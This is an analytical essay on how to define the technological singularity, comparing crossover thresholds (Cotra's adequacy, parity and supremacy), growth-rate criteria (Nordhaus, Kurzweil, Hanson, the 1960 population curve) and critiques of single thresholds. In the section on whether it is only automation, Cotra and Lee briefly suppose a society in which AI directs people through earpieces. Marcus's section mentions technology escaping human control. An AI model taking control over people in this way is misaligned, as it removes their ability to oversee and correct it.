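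Jones's last case is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving employees at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He puts Claude's cost at a thousandth of his own. Meanwhile, spending on AI data centres had been growing steadily, roughly doubling each year, to the equivalent of 2% of US economic output.

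Jones concludes that people may have less time to adjust than the two decades horses had. He never mentions the singularity, and his argument is about how suddenly machines reach equivalence. It supports the crossover definition only because it describes an abrupt change that doesn't require self-improvement, since horses disappeared even though engines did not design better engines.

The three cases involve different kinds of evidence. The horse figures are population counts, which fell because owners stopped replacing their animals. The chess figures are game results, and grandmasters still exist although they lose to computers. In Jones's office, staff took their questions elsewhere. Machines overtook people or animals in all three cases, but only horses nearly vanished. The outcome depends on what people wanted from those who were overtaken.

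His office case also differs from the translator's. At a thousandth of the cost, Claude was presumably cheaper than Jones long before anyone used it for these questions, but its answers weren't good enough. Once they were, the staff had no reason to hesitate over price, which may be why the change took only six months. Much of Claude's work was also new. Even if it had taken over all 4,000 questions, another 26,000 a month would be ones nobody had been asking Jones and his colleagues, whether because the company had grown or because people ask more when they don't have to interrupt a colleague. Jones also says that answering questions was only part of his job.

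### Removing the humans

Jones's cases concern single tasks, but most work combines many tasks that people and machines do together. Neither does the whole job alone, so it's difficult to say which is better. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra addresses this by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all its humans disappeared, and what would happen if all its AI systems did.

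She was dissatisfied with her earlier definition, which counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. She admits that the 25% was arbitrary, and her new thresholds don't require such a number. The choice of definition matters because changing it can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

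- *Adequacy* is the first point at which removing the humans costs a sector less than 100% of its output. The AIs can just about keep going alone, however badly.
- *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AIs would hurt the sector more than removing the humans.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the humans would raise productivity.

A sector can depend heavily on machines and still be far from adequacy, as farming shows. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery. But without people they would fall by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. A 90% loss without machines therefore doesn't mean that people contribute only the remaining 10%.

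The thresholds can also be written in symbols. Let Y(H, A) be the output of a sector with humans H and AIs A, scaled so that output is 100 when both are working. The first row of the table uses Cotra's estimates for farming, with farm machinery in place of AI, and the other figures are invented.

| Stage | Condition | Output without humans | Output without machines or AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | Y(0, A) = 0 | 0 | under 10 |
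| Just past adequacy | Y(0, A) > 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Just past parity | Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0) | 45 | 40 |
| Just past supremacy | Y(0, A) > Y(H, A) | 101 | 20 |

At parity, the AIs as a group matter more than the people as a group, but people can still be better at many important parts of the work. In the invented figures, dismissing the people would cut output by more than half, so an employer would be foolish to do it. Supremacy is the point at which the employer gains by dismissing everyone.

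Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. Someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar should now use computers alone. A person paired with a computer can draw against another computer by deferring to the partner on every move, but then the person adds nothing except expense. This took some time to happen. In 1993 Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and as late as 2020 Kendiukhov wrote that such teams could beat both people and programs playing alone. Kendiukhov's claim doesn't strictly contradict Cotra's, because Cotra's standard includes cost. But a definition of the singularity should make clear whether it requires computers to beat people or to do better without their help.

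Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also uses parity, which it describes as the point at which a company would do better to fire all its humans in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. This differs slightly from Cotra's comparison, which removes the AIs altogether, but it is closer to managers' experience because many of them remember how they worked in 2020.

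The thresholds are easier to define than to observe. Cotra says people won't easily know when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to systems that might only just be able to continue it. She thinks current systems would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not be completely shocked to learn that they had already crossed the threshold. The test for parity is also hypothetical, because nobody will remove every human and then every AI to compare the damage. Supremacy should be visible in hiring, since employers would save money by doing without people. Of the three, supremacy best fits the claim that anyone can see a crossover happen.

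Cotra expects AI research to speed up enormously around parity, so her thresholds mark stages on the way to an explosion as well as steps past human ability. She doesn't offer them as a definition of the singularity.

### Whether it is only automation

People who define the singularity by self-improvement can object that if AI passes human ability but progress doesn't accelerate, the result is only automation. Machines have been overtaking people at particular jobs for centuries, and society adjusted each time. If AI overtakes translators and doctors, a historian might describe it as a large episode in the same process.

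This objection is right for any single task. Computers surpassed humans at chess without changing much outside chess. If surpassing humans at one task were enough to count as a singularity, there would already have been many.

But Cotra's farming example suggests how a broad crossover would differ from past automation. In every major sector of the economy, she observes, removing the humans has always cut output by 100%. Farm machinery vastly increased what each farmer could produce, but farming still needed farmers, and the jobs that displaced farm workers moved into needed people too. A sector that kept running with nobody in it would be new, even if its machines never improved again. If that happened across most sectors, displaced workers would no longer be able to move to other work where employers still needed them. Their prospects would be much the same whether the machines were improving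 by 5% or 500% a year.

Vinge partly agreed with the objectors. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work and eventually cause "true technological unemployment", but he listed this among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. For him, the singularity itself was the arrival of superhuman minds, so counting the mass replacement of workers as the singularity is a looser standard than his.

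In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon such a replacement could occur, using a stricter test than adequacy in one sector. They ask whether AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Lee thinks people and robots will remain complements for a long time. He says that for most jobs, a simple robot that does 90% of the task is cheaper than a humanoid one, provided a person is there to put a box of parts beside it. A machine might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the remaining 1%.

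Lee's argument shows how machines could surpass people at nearly every task and still fall short of adequacy. If the last 1% of tasks is essential, removing the humans would still stop all output. Cotra replies that humanoid robots are probably limited more by their ability to think than by their bodies, and that better AI would let them handle unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. The two disagree by decades about when this will happen. They agree that, well before robots could do everything themselves, AI could direct a society in which people did only manual work, following instructions through earpieces. Lee hopes nobody would put up with it. Such a society would fail the test of removing its humans, but few of them would consider it ordinary automation.

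Even where machines can do the whole job, adopting them takes time. *What will be left for us to work on?* separates improvements in AI models from the products that make them useful, the first attempts to use those products, and the later reorganisation of work around them. Its example is software engineering, where programmers needed coding agents, not just better models, and at first used them in ways that didn't suit serious software. A test can therefore show that machines have passed human ability well before most employers act on it. Jones's colleagues could switch within months because asking Claude a question required no new machinery and no change to anyone else's job. A hospital would first have to settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

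## The case for defining it by growth rates

People who define the singularity by growth rates think it comes when the economy, or technology as a whole, grows far faster than it ever has, regardless of what machines can do in a test. They therefore care a great deal whether that hospital buys its machine this year or in ten years. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) sets the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year.

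The case for defining the singularity by economic growth is that growth changes how people live and statisticians already measure it. At 3% a year, output roughly triples over a 40-year career. At 20%, it grows almost 1,500-fold. Telling these apart doesn't require a theory of intelligence or an agreed list of human abilities. The definition also excludes machines that beat every expert in a trial but have no effect outside it. However, Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil, so a sensible threshold would apply to the whole world and to growth that lasts for years.

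### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's version concerns technology more than the economy. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the products of each stage of technology help people create the next, so the pace keeps rising. Progress with any one method follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but people then switch to a new method, as engineers moved to transistors when vacuum tubes stopped getting faster. Together, these successive S-curves look like one smooth exponential. Kurzweil thinks the growth rate also rises, because a successful industry attracts bigger budgets.

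In a 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A rate that doubles every ten years produces roughly this figure. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the ten decades are worth 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, or 20,460 in total. But every decade brings twice as much progress as the one before, so this growth pattern doesn't single out any decade as the singularity.

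Kurzweil's dates therefore rest on comparisons with humans rather than on the shape of the curve. He expects human-level AI by 2029, as judged by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanging text messages cannot tell the machine from a person. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on that date. He puts the singularity itself in 2045, calling it "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". By then, he projects, people would be building computers with a billion times the power of all the human brains alive in 2005.

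Kurzweil thus gives little support to equating the singularity with human-level AI, since he puts sixteen years between them. Yet although he argues from growth rates, he dates the singularity by a level, because his criterion for 2045 is also a comparison with human brains, with a much higher threshold. His choice of a billion for that threshold seems arbitrary, and it affects the date. If computing power doubled every year, a threshold of a thousand would bring the date forward by about twenty years.

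### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for breaks in the growth rate of world output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of output since two million BC. In his preferred model, history consists of three *growth modes*, each with its own fixed doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy |
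|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling only every 15 years or so. He explained this by a very gradual change from farming to industry that would be half complete in 2020. If a fourth mode of growth is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

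Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called the past jumps singularities and suggested that another might lie ahead. He wrote that a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range is roughly right only if the starting doubling time is 6.3 years, as in his earlier model.

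He estimated the date of the next jump from the number of doublings in each mode. The economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and, by 2008, ten times under industry. On that pattern, the next jump was overdue. If industry lasts sixteen doublings, the number he gives for the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, the jump comes by about 2075.

Two jumps are a small sample, and the oldest output figures are guesses about population. Hanson tested his method using only the data up to 1900. His preferred model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while a simpler model predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model also implies that the world economy should have been growing by between 5% and 6% a year around 2020, with the rate still rising. Actual growth was about 3%, which counts against that model,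 though less clearly against the idea of growth modes.

Hanson suggests that human-level machine intelligence could cause the next singularity. An improvement in farming, mining or transport couldn't, because each is now only a small part of a rich economy. Labour is a much larger part, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Hanson stresses that this doesn't require machines to become ever more intelligent. In his account, the singularity happens because machines catch up with people, but it is called a singularity because growth jumps.

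### The population curve that ended in 2026

An older approach fits one accelerating curve to the whole of history. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois did this for world population in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in November 1960.

Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can communicate and work together, so the three researchers supposed that a larger population would be better at supporting itself and would grow at a faster rate:

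dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1+1/k),

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. This is the growth equation with an exponent above 1, so its solution reaches infinity on a definite date t₀:

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

They used 24 estimates of population between the time of Christ and 1958 to calculate that K was 179 billion, k was 0.99 and t₀ was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Since k is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until t₀. It matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

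At the start of 2025, 1.87 years were left. Dividing 179 billion by 1.87 to the power 0.99, which is 1.86, gives about 96 billion people. The Greek news site Enikos noted in its account of the forecast that the real population was 8.2 billion.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual, roughly (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
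| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

World population stayed ahead of the curve for three decades. The cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population began to fall behind in about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that it was still ahead in 1994. Population and the curve were then so close that whether population was ahead depends on which estimate one uses.

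Population fell below the curve because birth rates had been falling since the late 1960s, as societies changed and people had smaller families. The world's birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. Population had been ahead of the curve, so it took about 25 years to fall behind. Growth rates would have shown the slowdown sooner. The curve requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 53% at the start of 2025. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s, then declined, and was below 1% when that date came.

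TIME reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to its growth. The failure still matters for other curves of this kind, because a good fit to two thousand years of data could not show that the mechanism behind it would last another forty.

Alexander (2019) offers an explanation in *1960* that keeps part of the theory. More people had meant more inventions, and inventions had allowed the world to support more people. The loop broke when families became smaller, because inventions no longer led to more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. If he is right, the population curve ended for a reason that might not apply to machines. However, this argument depends on the proposed mechanism and no longer on extrapolating the curve.

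### A Tuesday in 2034

In early 2026 Cam Pedersen applied a similar method to AI in a half-joking post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He chose five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months
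- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot

To each he fitted the hyperbola

x(t) = k / (t_s − t) + c,

where t_s is the date on which the curve reaches infinity. He tried one value of t_s after another, found the best k and c for each, and recorded how well the curve matched the data.

Pedersen points out that this procedure can return a "date of the singularity" that is just the end of the search range. If t_s is very far away, the hyperbola is almost straight over the few years for which there are data, and a straight line usually fits noisy data quite well. The fit then keeps improving as t_s moves further off, so a program that searches up to 2100 returns 2100, and one that searches up to 2200 returns 2200. He therefore counted a series only if its fit was best at a date inside the range and got worse on either side.

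Only the count of papers passed, and it put the date on a Tuesday in 2034. When a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because the scores had never influenced it. He concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating.

The data don't support the first half of that conclusion. MMLU scores cannot rise above 100%, so they could never have curved towards infinity. The Copilot series has only two data points, too few to show a curve. For the amount of text per dollar, Pedersen fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data, which means exponential growth.

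The result for the papers has a different weakness. Pedersen compared the hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A hyperbola can run through the first, fourth and sixth of these values and miss the others by less than 1.5, yet it reaches infinity about fourteen months after the last one, while the quantity itself never does. So a best date inside the search range shows only that a series bends upwards, not that it has a finite-time singularity.

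### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus starts from the mechanism and asks what else economists should see if a singularity is approaching. He estimates that computing has become cheaper by an average of 53% a year since 1940, but this alone implies little about the economy as a whole, because people still need food, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily people switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose the price of information falls by 10% compared with everything else. With an elasticity of 1.25, producers buy so much more information that their spending on it rises by nearly 3% relative to their other spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, that relative spending falls by about 5%. Information gradually comes to dominate production in the first case but matters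 less and less in the second, however fast it improves.

If information capital (computers, software and the like) does take over, output depends almost entirely on capital that is itself a product of the economy. More capital produces more output, and some of this output becomes more capital. The growth rate of output is then

g = h + s·c·e^(ht),

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people save and c is a constant. The growth rate itself grows exponentially. In a simulation with h at 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth looks unremarkable for decades and goes off the chart after about 70 years. Output is still finite on every date, so this economic singularity is not a finite-time one. Nor does it involve faster innovation, since h never changes, as *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson's comment on the paper, points out.

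Nordhaus first checked whether consumers might cause a milder acceleration by spending ever more on the goods that get cheaper fastest. Data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929 suggested a slight drag on growth instead, of about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on US production.

| Expected sign of a singularity | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Elasticity close to 1 |
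| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information takes a larger share of all capital | Positive | Rising, but over a century from dominance |
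| Unexplained productivity gains appear outside the IT industries | Negative | No broad rise |

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving faster than the figures show, the industries that use them should have unexplained gains. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

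That conclusion was reasonable for the technology he measured, but his data end in about 2015, and a straight-line projection can't account for a new kind of machine that replaces labour more easily than earlier ones did. If AI raised the elasticity, capital's share would start to climb faster than any past trend. According to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. The tests are more useful as a regularly updated scoreboard, which is how Nordhaus described them.

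Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does this with the six indicators from the version Nordhaus published in 2021. It sets rules in advance for how strongly each reading counts as evidence. It also warns that readings consistent with an AI takeoff don't prove that one is coming.

The dispute over American productivity shows why they are cautious. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who had noticed that output in information and communication industries was rising while employment fell. He inferred that AI was making a large contribution. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* examines the whole economy and gives reasons for doubt. Annual growth in labour input through 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output grew almost as fast as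 before. Firms can produce that pattern by shedding surplus staff after a downturn. Growth in capital input also fell, though one would expect it to rise if firms were replacing workers with machines.

### When output lags behind ability

Even a large change in what machines can do may take years to appear in any of these figures. In a passage from his 2024 book that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, Kurzweil acknowledges this difficulty, calling it a mystery that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s while information technology was transforming business.

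Part of the answer is that people use the new tools for only a small share of their working hours. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in 5.7% of all working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by less than 6%, as a one-time gain. Spread over three years, this adds under two percentage points to annual growth. That would not meet a definition with a 20% growth threshold, although the change would be enormous for the people whose output doubled.

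Spending on AI can also raise growth before the AI proves useful. Ovide (2026) reports in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some economists credit this spending with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others think its effect was minimal. Much of the disagreement is about imports. When a company spends a billion dollars on foreign chips, statisticians add a billion to investment and subtract a billion for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Building a data centre domestically does add to GDP, even before anyone knows whether the models it will run are any good.

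An economic historian who wants to know when the world economy changed can wait thirty years for the data. The lag matters more to a government that wants a warning. If it waited for growth of 20% before preparing for powerful AI, the technology would already have spread through most of the economy.

Growth rates also don't show who gains. The economies that Nordhaus and Hanson describe would both pass the 20% threshold. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages eventually rise by 200% a year because labour stays useful, even as its share of total income shrinks, so even workers with no property would become rich. In Hanson's account, if machines can do every task, wages fall too low for most people to live on and income goes to the owners of land and businesses, so workers with no property would depend on other people's generosity.

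## The case against a single threshold

Anyone who defines the singularity by ability, self-improvement or growth has to specify a threshold. Some critics think there is no such threshold. They variously argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, that machines overtake people at one task after another over decades, or that the word "singularity" is too vague to be useful.

### No single ladder

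University of Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object to comparing human and machine intelligence in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), published by the university. People learn continuously by acting in the world, and they have goals because they must eat, sleep and belong. A language model has no body and no needs, and its internal settings stay fixed once training ends, yet it can draft a contract better than nearly anyone. Riemer and Peter say that asking which is more intelligent "does not compute", because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

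Two things can differ in kind and still be comparable. A steam engine has no muscles, but a haulier could compare it with a horse by the load it pulled and what it cost to run. Riemer and Peter make this kind of comparison themselves when they write that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks. Their argument therefore rules out only a crossover in intelligence as a whole, not crossovers on single tasks.

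Test scores provide a better argument for their conclusion. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so IQ is a tolerable summary. AI models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, and the research organisation Epoch AI combines them into one figure, its Capabilities Index. But a measure that ranks people against people, or models against models, may not work for comparing people with models. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can probably also make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a model's proof is no evidence of how it would manage there. *Jaggedness*, the unevenness of AI ability compared with people's, is therefore a problem for any overall comparison.

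*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison, not a formal property of problem-solving. But a sociological comparison can still have a date, just as demographers can say when a country's city dwellers began to outnumber its villagers once they agree on what counts as a city.

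*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and assumes a single scale, using a measure devised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here V is how well an agent π can expect to do in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count for more, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The measure puts people and machines on one continuum, so *From AGI to ASI* treats exact thresholds as unnecessary. But no general method exists for calculating K, so nobody can work out the score of a person or a machine. K also depends on the programming language, so the weights are partly a matter of choice.

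### Order without distance

Measures of general capability have another weakness, which is that they lack a good vertical axis. They can put systems in order without showing how far apart they are. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. These distances depend on the curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and put the models in much the same order, but with different gaps between them.

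METR's time horizon does have natural units. It measures the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI research, which is hard to believe.

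The missing axis matters much more for claims about how fast AI is improving than for claims that it has passed humans. As with Kelly's charts, redrawing the scale can make progress look faster or slower, but it doesn't change the date of a crossover. Knowing which score is higher is enough to show that a machine has passed a human standard on one test, but showing that intelligence is exploding also requires knowing how far apart the scores are.

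### A series of crossings

If every task has its own crossover, the singularity might be the whole series of crossovers. Robinson calls it "a rolling frontier" in *The Singularity Is Not an Event*, a post on the blog of the survey-research company CloudResearch. He says machines passed people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, at detecting certain cancers in medical images around 2020 and at protein folding around 2023. Each time, he says, people decided the task was a special case and kept waiting for the real singularity.

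Robinson thinks machines may never surpass humans in some areas. He cites a study of more than 6,200 people who rated the same supportive messages as more caring when they believed a human had written them. A better machine wouldn't close that gap, because the ratings depended on who people thought had written the message.

Even the individual crossovers are hard to date. In the same post, Robinson dates the crossover in protein folding to 2020. Biologists had mostly worked out protein structures by experiment, so the AlphaFold program replaced a laboratory procedure more than it surpassed a human skill. He dates the chess crossover to the year the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but by Andy Jones's figures, a grandmaster could still expect to win 90% of games against a computer three years later.

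Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue more carefully that AI overtakes people on one task after another. They limit their claim to bounded, well-specified, gradable tasks, and they give less weight to results AI companies report about their own products. On such tasks, AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or beating experts within one to two years. They think people keep an advantage in long projects that demand high reliability, new kinds of problems, recognising their own mistakes, learning from few examples and physical work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) likewise denies that human-level intelligence is a single threshold, and treats matching people in one domain, such as translation or coding, as evidence of specialised competence.

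A series of crossovers can still amount to an event if enough of them happen close together. Suppose that, out of a hundred tasks, machines passed people at five in fifty years and at sixty in the next five. Historians would probably single out those five years, whereas no decade would stand out if machines passed people at one task each year. The gaps in Robinson's list are nineteen, four and three years, but four examples chosen by one writer can't establish a trend. A better reason to expect bunching is that, as *Pathways to AGI* notes, single AI systems can now perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts, so one new model could pass people at many tasks at once.

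The consequences can also be more abrupt than the crossovers. If a warehouse depends on twenty essential tasks and machines master one each year, it still needs people in year 19 but can run without them in year 20.

### Combining tasks into one date

People who want a single date can combine many tasks into one measure. Suppose we score a machine's performance as a percentage of a human professional's. It starts at 60 in contract drafting and gains 10 points a year, starts at 40 in diagnosis and gains 6, and starts at 10 in plumbing and gains 2.

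| What counts as the crossover | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Passing people at any one task | Year 4 |
| Passing 100 on average, with half the weight on contracts | Early in the ninth year |
| Passing people at most of the tasks | Year 10 |
| Passing 100 on average, with equal weights | Midway through the eleventh year |
| Passing 100 on average, with half the weight on plumbing | Year 14 |
| Passing people at every task | Year 45 |

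Where the table gives one task half the weight, the other two get a quarter each. Each rule gives a definite date, but the dates are up to 41 years apart. An average also lets strength at one task make up for weakness at another. In year 14, the machine is twice as good as a lawyer at contracts but only 38% as good as a plumber at plumbing, and its skill at contracts doesn't help someone who needs a plumber. Averaging also requires meaningful distances between scores, which general measures of capability lack.

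*A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines ten cognitive domains into one score, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. According to the paper, AI systems can use their strengths to cover for profound weaknesses, which can make them look more capable than they are. If the ten domains count equally, a system that can't form any lasting memories could still score 90%.

Counting wins avoids averaging across different scales. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) groups tasks into families and scores each family by dividing the AI's average lead over a team of experts by the standard error of that lead. A score of 2 or more might count as a win, and *coverage* is the share of families that the AI wins. But the standard error shrinks as a test gets longer. Suppose the AI leads by an average of half a point and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of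 10 points. The score is 0.5 on a test of 100 tasks and 2.5 on a test of 2,500, so the same AI wins only on the longer test. The count also depends on how people divide tasks into families.

Successful automation changes prices, so a threshold that weights tasks by price depends on which year's prices it uses, even though prices seem less arbitrary as weights because they reflect what people will pay for each kind of work. Suppose machines overtake people at tasks that made up 60% of spending on work in 2020, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%. If people buy the same amounts as before, then of every $100 spent, the $60 for those tasks becomes $6 and the other $40 stays the same. Machines then lead in 60% of work by value at 2020 prices but only 13% at the new ones, so they would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", only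 at 2020 prices.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that whoever claims success usually chooses the tasks and can change the list afterwards. Opponents could prevent this by agreeing in advance on the tasks, the weights and which year's prices to use. They would then have a date they could both accept, though others could reasonably prefer a different bundle. Only the first and last crossovers need no weights. The first happened long ago, perhaps with arithmetic, and the last may never happen if Robinson is right about supportive messages.

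### LeCun's teenage driver

When Musk announced in November that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, responded by pointing to the jaggedness of AI's abilities. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply in full. LeCun said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions (level-5 self-driving), even though developers have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot came close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

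A definition of general intelligence that requires driving excludes too many people. Millions of adults never learn to drive, and blind people cannot, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Four researchers made a similar argument in *Nature* in February. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they argued that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, so motor skills should not be a requirement. A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* replied that the point of having a body is to receive feedback from an environment and adapt to it. Hawking could do that throughout his life, so he meets the critic's standard too.

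LeCun has a better standard. In May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he said that people show intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not by the skills they already have. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, likewise measures intelligence by how fast an agent learns new tasks. By this measure, people who can't drive don't count as less intelligent, because they can show how quickly they learn in other ways. The driving example is then evidence that machines learn slowly.

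One user objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, or about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Even one billion hours would be ten thousand times as much, so counting those years reduces the gap but still leaves a large one. A better objection is that level 5 is the wrong comparison, because few people would trust a 17-year-old with 20 hours' practice to drive in all conditions. Another user noted that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

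The reply to Musk also fits poorly with LeCun's own paper. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the natural reference point for AI and argue that people are not generally intelligent either. They note that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Hassabis and Musk had objected that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also recommend specialised systems, saying that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. By that reasoning, it isn't strange for a system to prove theorems but be unable to drive.

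The paper's alternative still relies on a threshold, but one in the ability to learn. It describes an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do. AI could also cross this threshold at different times for different tasks, since a machine might learn languages faster than people and driving more slowly. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide whether to measure learning in hours, examples or money.

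### A word with several meanings

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives who use the word have defined it. He tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. There is no age of abundance, people have not merged with machines through brain implants, and technology has not escaped human control. He also does not think the future has become impossible to foresee. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that current AI can do. He doubts there will ever be a "single magic moment".

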